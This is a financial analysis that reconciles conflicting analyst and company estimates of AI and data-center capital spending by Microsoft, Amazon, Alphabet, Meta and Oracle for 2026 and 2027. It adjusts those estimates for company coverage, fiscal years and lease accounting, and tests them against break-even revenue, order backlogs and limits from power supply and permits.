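The Bloomberg consensus of $777 billion on 31 July covered all five companies, so it is comparable with the $770–795 billion guidance rather than with NDTV's range. It is $5.5 billion, or less than 1%, below the midpoint of the guidance. Subtracting Oracle's $50 billion leaves $727 billion for the other four companies, which is also within their September range.

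The consensus may have been slightly low that day because some analysts had not yet updated their estimates for Amazon's new guidance. Before Amazon's results, analysts expected it to spend $206.1 billion in 2026, according to figures S&P Global collected. The new guidance was $13.9 billion higher.

The consensus rose by $14 billion over the next three days, almost exactly the amount by which analysts had underestimated Amazon. The match may be partly coincidence, because the two consensus figures come from different data firms and analysts who followed Microsoft's guidance down should have lowered the total. Chief Investment Officer's chart gives only a total for the five companies, so it doesn't show which forecasts changed. Still, a revision for Amazon is enough to explain the rise without any new optimism about the industry.

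The rise took the consensus to $791 billion, near the top of the five-company guidance.

### What remains of JPMorgan's lower figure

JPMorgan's company list is unknown, so its $697 billion has to be tested on two assumptions. If it covers the five companies, it is $73–98 billion below the September guidance. Subtracting $50 billion for Oracle would leave $647 billion for the other four, $48 billion below the low end of their spring guidance. JPMorgan would have had to expect the companies to miss their own plans by a wide margin while its credit strategists were raising their forecast of technology-sector borrowing.

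If the $697 billion covers four companies, it is $23–48 billion below their September guidance but just above the bottom of their spring guidance of $695–725 billion. If JPMorgan compiled its total before the July results, the gap could reflect timing rather than a different view of spending. Jefferies' $695 billion equals the low end of the spring guidance.

On that assumption, the $103 billion between JPMorgan and Bloomberg breaks down as follows:

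- Oracle accounts for about $50 billion.
- Bloomberg's figure is $17.5 billion above the midpoint of the September guidance.
- The July updates raised the midpoint for the four companies by $22.5 billion.
- JPMorgan's figure is $13 billion below the midpoint of the spring guidance.

Only the last item would reflect JPMorgan's own view of the companies, and at 2% of the total it is too small to matter much to a bond buyer. The second item may also reflect a difference of opinion, but it could equally come from Oracle's spending or Microsoft's leases.

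The four-company reading is more plausible. But if CoStar correctly describes the estimate as US data center investment, the fit with the spring guidance is a coincidence, and adjusting for Oracle won't make the $697 billion comparable with the other figures.

The next table puts the main estimates on both bases, in billions of dollars, using $50 billion for Oracle throughout.

| Estimate for 2026 | As published | Four companies | Five companies |
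|---|---|---|---|
| September guidance | Sum of company figures | 720–745 | 770–795 |
| End-October guidance (EconoTimes) | 720–740 | 720–740 | 770–790 |
| NDTV | 720–760 | 720–760 | 770–810 |
| Morales, 31 July | 745 | 745 | 795 |
| Bloomberg consensus, 31 July | 777 | 727 | 777 |
| Bloomberg consensus, 3 August | 791 | 741 | 791 |
| Bloomberg's report, 25 September | 800 | 750 | 800 |
| JPMorgan, if it counts four companies | 697 | 697 | 747 |
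| JPMorgan, if it counts five companies | 697 | 647 | 697 |

Once adjusted to cover the same five companies, all the estimates except JPMorgan's fall between $777 billion and $800 billion, a spread of about 3%, using the midpoint of each range. Some of these estimates assume that Oracle spends $50 billion. If it spends $70 billion, the guidance for the five companies becomes $790–815 billion, and the July consensus of $777 billion looks too low.

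### The error of comparing different groups

Bloomberg's $800 billion estimate is $60 billion above the $740 billion midpoint of NDTV's range, but about $50 billion of that gap is Oracle, which Bloomberg includes and NDTV does not. Most of the gap therefore doesn't show that Bloomberg is more optimistic about AI. A bond buyer who mistook the full $60 billion for uncertainty about the other four companies might prepare for extra bonds that neither Amazon nor Meta planned to sell.

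This mistake is easy to make when a total is published without a list of companies. On 30 July Fortune wrote that hyperscalers and cloud providers had committed more than $800 billion to data centers and AI infrastructure, without naming the companies. The four companies' guidance that evening came to at most $745 billion, or $760 billion with Microsoft's old figure, so Fortune's total must include other companies or spending beyond 2026.

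Fortune's October total was $828 billion. The four companies' guidance accounted for at most $740 billion of that, which leaves at least $88 billion. If Oracle spent $50 billion, at least $38 billion would still have to come from one or more other companies, or from a wider definition of spending. TrendForce's nine-company forecast is close to Fortune's total, but it predates the July increases, so the similarity does not show that Fortune counted the same companies. Until it is known which companies Fortune counted, its total should not be read as a $28 billion increase on Bloomberg's September figure.

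Growth rates are also wrong when the two years cover different companies. The five companies spent $416 billion in 2025, according to the Bloomberg data in Chief Investment Officer, so the July consensus of $777 billion for 2026 implies growth of 87%. Dividing the four companies' September midpoint of $732.5 billion by the same $416 billion gives growth of only 76%. The second calculation understates growth because it includes Oracle in 2025 but not in 2026.

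## Check what each figure counts and over which twelve months

Different definitions of capex distort growth rates more than they distort the 2026 totals. In calendar 2025, Microsoft's capex was about $118 billion including finance leases, but only $83 billion in cash payments. Because of this $35 billion difference, a 2025 total of about $410 billion for the four companies is almost as high as another of $416 billion for the five. For the same reason, readers can't check NDTV's growth rate of 77% without knowing which 2025 total it starts from.

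### What each company's guidance includes

Most capex figures start from the cash a company pays for property and equipment, as reported in its cash-flow statement. Companies differ in how they treat leases and money they get back.

Suppose Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each took a 15-year finance lease on a data center worth $15 billion. Microsoft would count the full $15 billion as capex when the lease starts, although it would have paid almost nothing by then. Meta would count only the part of each year's payments that repays the $15 billion, an average of $1 billion a year. Amazon would count nothing, because it lists those repayments separately as financing. None of the three would count an operating lease as capex, since accounting treats it more like ordinary rent.

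Microsoft confirmed in July that its guidance includes finance leases and excludes operating leases. Its capex also includes equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta has used one definition all year. Its first range for 2026, published in January, and its July range both include principal payments on finance leases.

Amazon's purchases of equipment and other capital assets in calendar 2025 came to $131.8 billion, or $128.3 billion net of proceeds from equipment sales and incentives. Both figures can be calculated from its second-quarter results (Amazon, 2026), which reported purchases of $173.0 billion for the twelve months to June 2026. Subtracting the $98.4 billion from the first half of 2026 and adding the $57.2 billion from the first half of 2025 gives $131.8 billion. The same calculation for proceeds gives $3.5 billion. Amazon uses the net figure to calculate free cash flow.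 Press reports compared the $220 billion guidance with $128 billion, which matches the net figure, so the guidance is probably net as well.

The choice makes little difference for Amazon. Proceeds were $2.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $4 billion at an annual rate, and principal payments on finance leases were only $1.6 billion in 2025.

The table summarizes the definitions. For Alphabet and Oracle, the calculations below assume the simplest measure, cash purchases.

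| Company | What the guidance counts | Finance leases |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Property and equipment received, whether or not yet paid for | Full value when the lease starts |
| Meta | Purchases of property and equipment | Principal repaid during the year |
| Amazon | Cash purchases minus sale proceeds and incentives (probable) | Left out |
| Alphabet and Oracle | Cash purchases (assumed) | Left out (assumed) |

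### Convert Microsoft's fiscal years

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so calendar 2025 consists of the second half of fiscal 2025 and the first half of fiscal 2026. The table shows each quarter's figure in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Fiscal year | Capex including finance leases | Cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 2025 | 21.4 | 16.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 2025 | 24.1 | 17.1 |
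| July–September 2025 | 2026 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| October–December 2025 | 2026 | 37.5 | 29.9 |
| Calendar 2025 | | 117.9 | 83.1 |
| January–March 2026 | 2026 | 31.6 | 30.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 2026 | 41.0 | 35.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 2027 | 45.2 | 39.4 |
| First nine months of 2026 | | 117.8 | 106.0 |

Some of these figures have to be calculated. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* puts capex for April–June 2026 at $41 billion, up 70% from a year earlier, which implies $24.1 billion for April–June 2025. The same article puts fiscal 2026 capex at more than $145 billion. Subtracting the other three quarters leaves at least $31.6 billion for January–March 2026.

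The conversion fits Microsoft's latest guidance. To reach the $170 billion it now expects for calendar 2026, Microsoft would have to spend about $52 billion in the last quarter. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that the company forecast more than $50 billion.

Treating a fiscal-year figure as a calendar-year figure causes a large error. The $145 billion for fiscal 2026 is $27 billion too high for calendar 2025 and $25 billion too low for calendar 2026. Averaging two fiscal years reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Microsoft (2026) reported cash purchases of $64.6 billion in fiscal 2025 and $115.9 billion in fiscal 2026. The average, about $90 billion, is $7 billion more than Microsoft paid in calendar 2025 because it includes the first half of 2026, when spending was much higher.

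Summaries of results can also mix the two definitions. Quartr's *Microsoft (MSFT) Q3 2025 earnings summary* gives capex of $21.4 billion for January–March 2025 and $47.5 billion for the nine months to March. The quarterly figure includes finance leases. The nine-month figure counts only cash payments, since it equals the $64.6 billion for the fiscal year minus the $17.1 billion paid in April–June. Subtracting the quarterly figure from the nine-month figure gives $26.1 billion, which is not capex for the first six months under either definition.

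Oracle's figures are harder to convert to calendar years because its fiscal year ends in May and one of its quarters runs from December to February. The four quarters closest to calendar 2026 run from December 2025 to November 2026.

For a forecast, a weighted average of the two fiscal years is simpler. Five months of calendar 2026 fall in Oracle's fiscal 2026 and seven in fiscal 2027. If Oracle spent the planned $50 billion in fiscal 2026 and $70 billion in fiscal 2027, its calendar 2026 spending would be about $62 billion. That would raise the midpoint of the five companies' September guidance from $782.5 billion to about $794 billion, close to Bloomberg's $800 billion. The $70 billion is only an illustration. Every $10 billion of growth between Oracle's two fiscal years adds almost $6 billion to the calendar total.

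### Why Microsoft's two measures grew at different rates

Finance leases account for most of the difference between Microsoft's capex and its cash payments. In July–September 2025, capex exceeded cash payments by $15.5 billion. Microsoft reported that $11.1 billion of its capex was finance leases, mainly for large data centers. The other $4.4 billion of the difference was mostly equipment that had arrived before Microsoft paid for it.

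Microsoft's finance leases then fell to $6.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, as the company reported in January, and to $5.6 billion in April–June 2026. Cash payments therefore caught up with capex. In the first nine months of 2026, cash payments doubled from a year earlier, while capex rose 47%.

On the same day, the press reported two very different growth rates for Microsoft's capex in July–September 2026. The Chinese news agency 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reported that capex had risen 30% to $45.2 billion, while 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reported that cash capex had more than doubled to $39.4 billion. Both are correct, and Microsoft attributed the difference to the delay between receiving equipment and paying for it, and to the smaller share of finance leases.

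Analysts also forecast the two measures separately. They had expected $50.7 billion of capex including leases, and Microsoft reported $45.2 billion, 11% less. 格隆汇 put the cash figure 14.3% below expectations, which implies a forecast of about $45.9 billion. Comparing the $45.2 billion result, which includes leases, with the cash forecast would wrongly suggest that Microsoft had spent almost exactly what analysts expected.

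### Why the 2025 totals for four and five companies are so close

The four-company and five-company totals for 2025 differ by only $6 billion, but Oracle, the fifth company, spent far more than that. Its $50 billion plan for fiscal 2026 covered the last seven months of calendar 2025. At the plan's average monthly rate, those months alone would come to $29 billion. The four-company total must therefore include some spending that the five-company total leaves out.

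Microsoft's finance leases best explain the gap between the $410 billion and $416 billion totals. If the $410 billion includes them, counting only Microsoft's cash payments lowers the four-company total to about $375 billion, which leaves $41 billion of the $416 billion for Oracle. Using Amazon's gross purchases instead of its net figure lowers Oracle's amount to $37 billion. Either amount is plausible because Oracle's spending was rising toward $50 billion a year.

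As a separate check, CreditSights' February forecast implied that the five companies spent about $450 billion in 2025. That is $40 billion more than the four-company total of $410 billion, which gives almost the same figure for Oracle. The $450 billion and the $410 billion probably include Microsoft's finance leases, while the $416 billion does not. Smaller differences, such as Meta's lease payments, are unlikely to change this explanation.

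The definition also affects the 87% growth for 2026 in Vanguard's consensus chart, which uses Bloomberg data. The $416 billion for 2025 appears to be cash spending. The $777 billion for 2026 is close to the sum of the companies' guidance, which includes Microsoft's finance leases. If so, the chart compares cash spending in 2025 with a broader measure in 2026.

Including finance leases in both years gives growth of about 73%, from $450 billion to $777 billion in 2026. A cash comparison needs a lower 2026 figure, because Microsoft's capex exceeded its cash payments by $11.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or almost $16 billion at an annual rate. Subtracting the annual amount gives about $761 billion for 2026 and growth in cash spending of 83%.

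The 83% figure is more useful for estimating how much cash the companies need in 2026. But it overstates the growth in data-center capacity, because part of the increase comes from Microsoft buying more of its equipment and buildings instead of leasing them.

The same problem affects comparisons with the previous year. The chart in Chief Investment Officer gives $241 billion for 2024, so spending grew by 73% in 2025. Growth seems to be 14 percentage points higher in 2026, but about four of those points probably come from the change in definition.

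### Test NDTV's 77%

NDTV gave a range of $720–760 billion and growth of 77%. From a base of $410 billion, that rate gives $726 billion, close to the bottom of the range. The full range would mean growth of 76% to 85% from the same base, with 80% at the midpoint.

The 77% growth rate had already appeared with an earlier total of $725 billion for the same four companies. That total equals the top of their spring guidance and is 77% above $410 billion. NDTV, or its source, most likely updated the total after the July results but kept the old growth rate.

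The 77% increase may have been calculated from a different base. The midpoint of NDTV's range, $740 billion, is 77% above $418 billion, which is close to the five-company total of $416 billion for 2025. But $740 billion is 78% above $416 billion, and the writer would have had to compare four companies in 2026 with five in 2025.

Another possible explanation is that the base includes Amazon's gross purchases. This would raise the four-company base to about $413.5 billion, and the September guidance midpoint of $732.5 billion would be 77% higher. But NDTV would then have published a growth rate based on a total other than its own, so the explanation that it reused the old rate requires fewer assumptions.

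Neither 77% nor 80% is a consistent comparison, because Microsoft's accounting change in July excludes more of its future leases from capex. Under US accounting rules, a lease generally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and companies often set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a data center expected to last 15 years, but only 60% of the life of one expected to last 25. Under Microsoft's new estimate of how long its data centers last, such a lease is therefore an operating lease, which capex leaves out.

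Microsoft's new guidance of about $175 billion is 48% above its 2025 figure of $118 billion, and the old figure of $190 billion is 61% above it. The $190 billion is the better one to compare with 2025, because the 2025 figure includes leases that Microsoft might now classify as operating leases.

Without the accounting change, the four companies' September guidance of $735–760 billion would be 79% to 85% above the $410 billion base, or 82% at the midpoint. NDTV's 77% therefore understates the growth the companies had planned by about five percentage points, or roughly $20 billion.

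### Separate AI spending from total capex

Bloomberg described its $800 billion as spending on AI capacity, but the figure roughly matches the five companies' total capex. Their September guidance came to $770–795 billion for all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses and warehouse robots. If the $800 billion covered only AI, total capex would have to be well above what the companies had announced.

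The companies don't report AI capex separately. Amazon's net purchases rose by $66.1 billion in the twelve months to June, and it attributed most of the increase to AI. But it had spent $103 billion in the previous twelve months, and its statement doesn't show how much of that went on AI. Treating all of Amazon's capex as AI spending would include the whole $103 billion, but counting only the increase would leave out the data centers it was already building.

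Short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up about half of Microsoft's capex in July–September 2025 and three quarters a year later. 财联社 interpreted this as a shift toward equipment that earns revenue sooner. Much of the shift is real, since spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled, from $17 billion to $34 billion. But the share also rose because Microsoft had fewer finance leases on data centers in 2026, and these count as long-lived assets. Without the $11.1 billion of finance leases, the short-lived share in July–September 2025 would already have been about 73%.

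The short-lived share is also a poor measure of Microsoft's AI spending. It includes processors for ordinary cloud computing and regular replacements for old servers, and it leaves out buildings for AI servers, which account for some of the long-lived spending.

An estimate of AI and data center spending can be larger than an estimate of total capex. S&P expects six companies, the usual five plus SpaceX, to spend more than $7 trillion on data centers and AI from 2025 through 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*. The Bloomberg consensus for the five companies' total capex over the same years adds up to about $5.8 trillion. Dividing S&P's figure by the consensus total would give an AI share of more than 100%. SpaceX may explain part of the gap, and S&P may also expect more spending than the consensus does.

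Company capex figures cover spending worldwide. Microsoft, for example, added 31 data centers on five continents in April–June 2026. CoStar described JPMorgan's estimate as a figure for US data centers, which would leave out much of the companies' capex. Without a breakdown by country, readers can't reliably convert one figure into the other.

### What capex leaves out

By late October, the five companies had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future payments. Bloomberg counted $1.3 trillion in lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchase commitments, as reported in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Alphabet had the most, with over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had more than $800 billion.

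These commitments cannot be added to annual capex, because many of them run for decades. About $400 billion of Meta's total, almost half, is for data-center leases that have not yet begun, which it will pay for over as long as 30 years. Spread evenly over 30 years, that would be about $13 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of Meta's planned capex for 2026. Shorter leases would make the annual payments larger.

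Adding purchase commitments to capex would count some spending twice. If a company orders $10 billion of chips in 2026 for delivery in 2027, the order is a purchase commitment in 2026 and becomes capex in 2027. A good forecast of 2027 capex already includes it.

Other commitments never become capex. Bloomberg's count includes energy contracts and, for Alphabet and Amazon, payments for licensed content. Rent on operating leases is also a running cost. Amazon paid about $15 billion in such rent in 2025, for all kinds of property, and its operating cash flow already reflects that deduction. Subtracting both capex and rent from operating cash flow would deduct the rent twice.

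Lease commitments are also larger than the value of the buildings, because the payments include a financing cost. At an interest rate of 6.5%, a data center worth $15 billion would cost about $1.6 billion a year to lease for 15 years, or $24 billion in total. Under Microsoft's definition, a finance lease on that building would add $15 billion to capex, and an operating lease would add nothing. Microsoft will still pay for the data centers behind the $15 billion it removed from its 2026 guidance, as rent over the life of the leases.

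Bloomberg's count leaves out existing debt and leases that have already begun, so it doesn't cover everything the companies owe. The companies disclose their commitments differently. Microsoft's figures date from the end of June, while the others come from each company's latest report.

Some obligations may not appear in any of these figures. Mark Habib of S&P said in October that hyperscalers sometimes effectively guarantee a large data-center project or back a smaller AI company, EconoTimes reported. Company disclosures may omit some of the resulting obligations, and S&P had no estimate of their size.

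## Test the forecasts for 2027

Forecasts of 2027 capex ran from $870 billion to more than $1.3 trillion, a much wider range than for 2026. The lowest forecast rises to about $1.0 trillion when it is updated and Oracle is added. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about how quickly growth will slow. The companies' plans imply that they will be spending at a rate of about $1.0 trillion a year by the end of 2026, so a 2027 total of $1.1–1.2 trillion looks more likely than anything much lower.

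### The forecasts side by side

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), a press release of 27 August, gives the highest forecast for 2027. It covers the usual five companies plus SpaceX. The table compares it with the other forecasts, in billions of dollars, and shows each forecast's growth from the same source's 2026 figure.

| Forecaster | Reported by | Date | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
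|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 龙 | 12 June | Hyperscalers | 754 (implied) | 920 | 22% |
| Goldman, base case | 龙 | 12 June | Hyperscalers | 754 (implied) | 1,100 | 45% |
| Goldman, high case | 龙 | 12 June | Hyperscalers | 754 (implied) | 1,400 | 89% |
| JPMorgan | Estrada | June | Hyperscalers, not named | 650 | Over 1,100 | 69% |
| Jefferies | *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* | 24 July | Four | 695 | 870 | 25% |
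| Bloomberg consensus | Chief Investment Officer | 31 July | Five | 777 | 1,080 | 39% |
| S&P Global Ratings | S&P Global Ratings | 27 August | Five plus SpaceX | – | Over 1,300 | – |
| Goldman | 东方财富网 | 25 September | Five | 800 | 1,200 | 50% |

JPMorgan's 69% is the highest growth rate outside Goldman's high case, but only because JPMorgan's 2026 figure was so low. If 2026 spending is $800 billion, a rise to $1.1 trillion in 2027 would be 38%, about the same as the July consensus.

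Jefferies' forecast is low mainly because it leaves out Oracle and starts from a 2026 total that matches the companies' spring guidance. Applying its 25% growth rate to the September midpoint of $732.5 billion gives $917 billion for the four companies. Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion in its fiscal year to May 2027, according to the news site PPC Land. Adding Oracle's spending brings the total to about $1.01 trillion and cuts the gap to the July consensus from $210 billion to about $70 billion.

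S&P's figure of $1.3 trillion "by 2027" must be for one year, because the consensus for 2026 and 2027 together is almost $1.9 trillion. The release's title refers to AI infrastructure investment, while its findings call the same amount capital expenditure. S&P's inclusion of SpaceX probably explains little of the gap to Goldman's $1.2 trillion, since another Goldman study estimates that SpaceX will spend only $31 billion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027 together. Unless SpaceX spends far more than that on rockets and satellites, S&P's forecast for the other five companies is also higher than Goldman's.

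The other forecasts in the table are also for capex, but the older ones predate Microsoft's July accounting change. The change removed $15 billion of leases from capex for the second half of 2026. At the same pace, it would remove about $30 billion in 2027, so the June forecasts may include leases that later ones leave out.

The five companies' spending rose by $175 billion in 2025, and on the $800 billion estimate it will rise by $384 billion in 2026. For 2027, the July consensus was for a further rise of about $300 billion, while Goldman expected $400 billion and S&P roughly $500 billion. The annual increase would therefore shrink under the consensus forecast, stay about the same under Goldman's, and keep growing under S&P's.

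### What the companies' plans imply

These plans can quickly exceed a forecast, as Oracle's guidance shows. S&P had expected Oracle to spend $60 billion in fiscal 2027, but the company then guided to $90–95 billion. In July, S&P admitted that it had underestimated the investment needed and attributed most of the increase to component costs and new contracts.

If Oracle spent the planned $50 billion in fiscal 2026, the new guidance also raises its calendar 2026 spending to about $75 billion. The September guidance for all five companies then totals $795–820 billion, a range that includes Bloomberg's $800 billion.

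The late deliveries that Microsoft reported in October also push about $5 billion of its spending from 2026 into 2027.

The plans for late 2026 are a better test of the 2027 forecasts. To reach the low ends of their ranges, Alphabet has to spend about $63 billion in the fourth quarter and Meta $49 billion. Microsoft needs $52 billion. Amazon had about $124 billion left for the second half of the year, or $62 billion a quarter, and one-fourth of Oracle's annual guidance is about $23 billion. Together these amounts come to roughly $250 billion a quarter, or $1.0 trillion a year.

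From that starting point, capex would have to grow by about 4% a quarter to reach $1.1 trillion in 2027, 7–8% to reach Goldman's $1.2 trillion, and about 11% to reach S&P's $1.3 trillion. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Microsoft's capex grew by 10% and Meta's by 12%. The consensus therefore implies a sharp slowdown, and the adjusted Jefferies figure implies almost no growth after December.

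The companies could miss their fourth-quarter plans, which would lower the starting rate. But if the cause is late deliveries, as at Microsoft, most of the unspent money will move into 2027. A rush of chip deliveries at the end of the year would be more misleading, because it would push fourth-quarter spending above the normal rate.

### How Goldman gets above the consensus

In June, Hammond's team at Goldman assumed that AI would add investment worth 2–3% of GDP, as the railroad and car booms had, and forecast about $1.1 trillion for 2027.

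The analogy can give several totals, depending on the starting year and the share of GDP added. Goldman Sachs put AI investment inside the United States at $581 billion in 2026, and Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* gives the US share as 1.8% of GDP, which makes 1% of GDP about $323 billion. Adding 2–3% of GDP to the $154 billion that the five companies spent in 2023 gives $800 billion to $1.12 trillion. Starting from the $241 billion they spent in 2024 gives about $890 billion to $1.21 trillion. The September forecast of $1.2 trillion falls only within the second range, at the very top.

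The result also depends on what counts as AI investment. Goldman expects US AI spending to reach 2.5% of GDP in 2027, which leaves room for growth, since earlier build-outs peaked at about 2–5%. There is much less room if the measure is the hyperscalers' worldwide capex, which at the consensus of $1.1 trillion would equal about 3.4% of US GDP. Hammond's team said in September that this would be a larger share than in any technology investment cycle since the railroads of the late 19th century.

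Historical comparison gave too low a figure for 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion to match the telecom boom of the late 1990s. It also said spending could reach as much as $200 billion above the consensus of $527 billion. The companies' plans have since passed both levels.

Goldman reached its June high case of $1.4 trillion by a different method, adding up what the companies could fund from their own cash flow and the investment-grade bond market. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, and it would fall if bond buyers became less willing to lend.

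Two later Goldman figures of $1.4 trillion are easy to confuse with this one. The September note gives $1.4 trillion as the five companies' capex in 2028. In November, the bank forecast that AI spending on hardware and intellectual property would reach an annualized $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). That forecast covers more than the hyperscalers, and an annualized figure scales a short period's spending up to a full year. Goldman expected the annualized rate to pass $900 billion by the end of 2026, so a steady rise would put the total for 2027 at about $1.15 trillion.

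Spending in 2027 can also be estimated from chip sales. Goldman Sachs Global Institute's *Tracking Trillions* starts from forecasts of Nvidia's sales and works out the data centers and power supply that the chips would need. It estimates AI capex at $765 billion in 2026 and $1.01 trillion in 2027, an increase of 32%. The Nvidia forecasts date from 3 March, before the companies raised their plans in spring and summer, so newer data would probably give higher totals.

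### The $300 billion break-even

In September, Hammond's team estimated that the hyperscalers would need about $300 billion a year of AI revenue to break even on their spending. A study by Goldman's internet analysts under Eric Sheridan, summarized by Wallstreetcn, arrives at almost the same figure in these steps:

1. The five companies and SpaceX spend $1.73 trillion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027.
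2. About 70% of it buys servers, chips and networking equipment that last five years. The rest buys land and buildings, which the model writes off over 15 years. Depreciation, the yearly share of these costs, comes to about $276 billion.
3. A gigawatt (GW) of capacity costs $42 billion, so the money buys about 41 GW. Running it costs about $34 billion a year.
4. Revenue has to cover both amounts, about $310 billion a year.

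Sheridan's team estimated the revenue needed for a zero return at $920 billion over 2028–2030, or $307 billion a year. Hammond's $300 billion figure may come from the same model.

The break-even depends most on the assumed life of the chips. If they last three years instead of five, depreciation on the computing equipment rises from $242 billion to about $403 billion a year, and the break-even rises to about $470 billion. Nvidia releases new chips every year, which is one reason some analysts doubt the five-year figure.

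The break-even also depends on the amount invested. Hammond's own capex forecasts for 2026 and 2027 total $2.0 trillion, more than Sheridan's $1.73 trillion. Part of the difference is probably spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. If AI revenue had to pay back the full $2.0 trillion, the break-even would be about $360 billion a year.

Breaking even in this sense leaves nothing for interest or profit. For a 15% return, Sheridan's team calculated that the six companies need $1.42 trillion of revenue over the three years, about $473 billion a year. That target is lower than a 15% return might suggest, because it requires $129.5 billion of after-tax profit a year, which is 15% of only about half the money invested. Using half is reasonable if the assets are half worn out on average, but the buildings will wear out much more slowly.

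The target would be reachable at current prices. To return 15%, each gigawatt has to earn about $11.6 billion a year, and Morgan Stanley assumes that renting out AI chips brings in $22.9 billion. Rental prices could fall by about half before revenue dropped to Goldman's threshold. But prices are already under downward pressure, and the model also depends on customers using 60% of the capacity in 2028 and 85% in 2030.

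Those customers need income of their own. البيان reported that Hammond's team estimated AI users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns. If "strong" means Sheridan's 15%, the hyperscalers would collect almost half of what users spent. In June, Goldman found that only 2% of companies had quantified how much AI productivity gains added to their earnings, so spending on that scale was still some way off.

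The break-even is more useful for judging spending in 2028 and later than in 2027, because companies will place most of their 2027 orders before they know whether the revenue arrives. If it falls short, they are more likely to cut spending in 2028–2030 than in 2027. Goldman's internet team expects spending in 2028–2030 to total $4.14 trillion, about 18% more than the July consensus for the five companies.

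### Past misses and order backlogs

Analysts have underestimated this spending for years. Goldman Sachs found that the consensus at the start of 2024 and of 2025 implied growth of roughly 20%, but actual growth was above 50% in both years. Applying that 20% to the Bloomberg series gives the size of the misses in billions of dollars. The 2026 row uses the consensus from December 2025.

| Year | Early consensus | Actual or latest estimate | Excess |
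|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 185 | 241 | 30% |
| 2025 | About 289 | 416 | 44% |
| 2026 | 527 | 800 (estimate) | 52% |

Analysts also raised their 2027 forecast during 2026, from about $610 billion at the start of the year to $1.09 trillion by September. These figures come from subtracting the 2026 forecast from the combined forecast for both years, which rose from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion.

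Another miss as large as those in the table would be hard to finance. If spending in 2027 exceeded the $1.1 trillion consensus by 30%, the smallest excess in the table, it would reach $1.43 trillion. That is slightly above Goldman's June estimate of the most that cash flow and the bond market could support.

The record is also short and comes entirely from one boom. In 2023 the five companies' spending fell from $159 billion to $154 billion. Analysts have since become less cautious. In July they forecast that spending would grow by 39% in 2027, twice the growth they expected at the start of 2024 and 2025.

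Revisions were getting smaller by September. The consensus for 2027 rose by $160 billion between 12 June and 31 July, then by about $20 billion over the next eight weeks, although few companies reported results in that time. Goldman also expected smaller upside surprises, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). The article also attributes the $800 billion for 2026 to Hammond's team.

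S&P's forecasts changed even more than the consensus. *Ratings & Analysis*, an article in the bond-trading press, reported that S&P had drawn on first-quarter results to forecast that the five companies would spend $750 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2029, which implied growth of only 10% a year. By late August, S&P's ratings arm expected more than $1.3 trillion in 2027, including SpaceX. After such a large revision, S&P may have overcorrected, though its experience with Oracle gave it good reason to raise its figures.

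Order backlogs are the best evidence for the higher forecasts. At the end of June 2026, customers had contracted to buy about $1.69 trillion of future services from the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, 152% more than a year earlier. To meet Goldman's 15% target, the three companies need about $1 trillion of revenue in 2028–2030 from their 2026–2027 spending, equal to 59% of their combined backlog. Microsoft needs the equivalent of 40% of its own backlog, Amazon 68% and Alphabet 78%.

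This comparison makes the backlog look safer than it is. The companies will earn part of it before 2028, and they will use older data centers to fill some of the orders. The total also includes commitments unrelated to cloud computing. Above all, much of it comes from a few AI developers that depend on new funding from investors. If that funding stops, the hyperscalers could lose those orders just as their own lenders become more cautious.

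### Power, permits and chips

Hammond's team named shortages of electricity, labor and memory chips, and restrictions on building data centers, as possible limits on spending. The building restrictions look like the least serious of these for 2027. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 33.8 GW of capacity due that year across the 20 leading US states, with about three quarters already under construction. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) therefore called 2027 "largely locked in".

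At Goldman's $42 billion per gigawatt, the capacity under construction would cost about $1.06 trillion, close to the July consensus for all five companies. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because other companies own some of these sites and builders had already spent part of the money by November. But much of the spending still falls in 2027, because most of the cost is computing equipment, which owners install late in construction.

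Power is a tighter limit. JPMorgan does not expect large new power plants to start running until around 2029, so data centers opening before then will depend on existing plants or temporary generators. A site without a power contract at the end of 2026 is unlikely to add much to capital spending in 2027.

A chip shortage can lower capex by delaying purchases or raise it by increasing prices, as with Amazon's July increase, so a bond buyer can't assume that a shortage would reduce borrowing in 2027.

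### Estimates after the midterm elections

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress and the governorships of Texas, Georgia, New Mexico and Nevada, all important data center markets. The next day JPMorgan said it expected no major change to 2027 capex plans, because most of the projects were under construction and most had financing, as 财联社 reported. The bank saw the main risk from 2028 onward. Goldman also called the risk to AI investment limited.

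Voters had strongly opposed data centers. JPMorgan counted 45 local ballot measures to restrict them, including 20 in Ohio, and 42 of the 45 had passed or were leaning that way. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Economics counted 46 that had passed or were on track to, and that at least 17 measures were outright bans. These counts are a poor measure of lost capacity, since a ban in a town with no planned data center doesn't reduce capacity.

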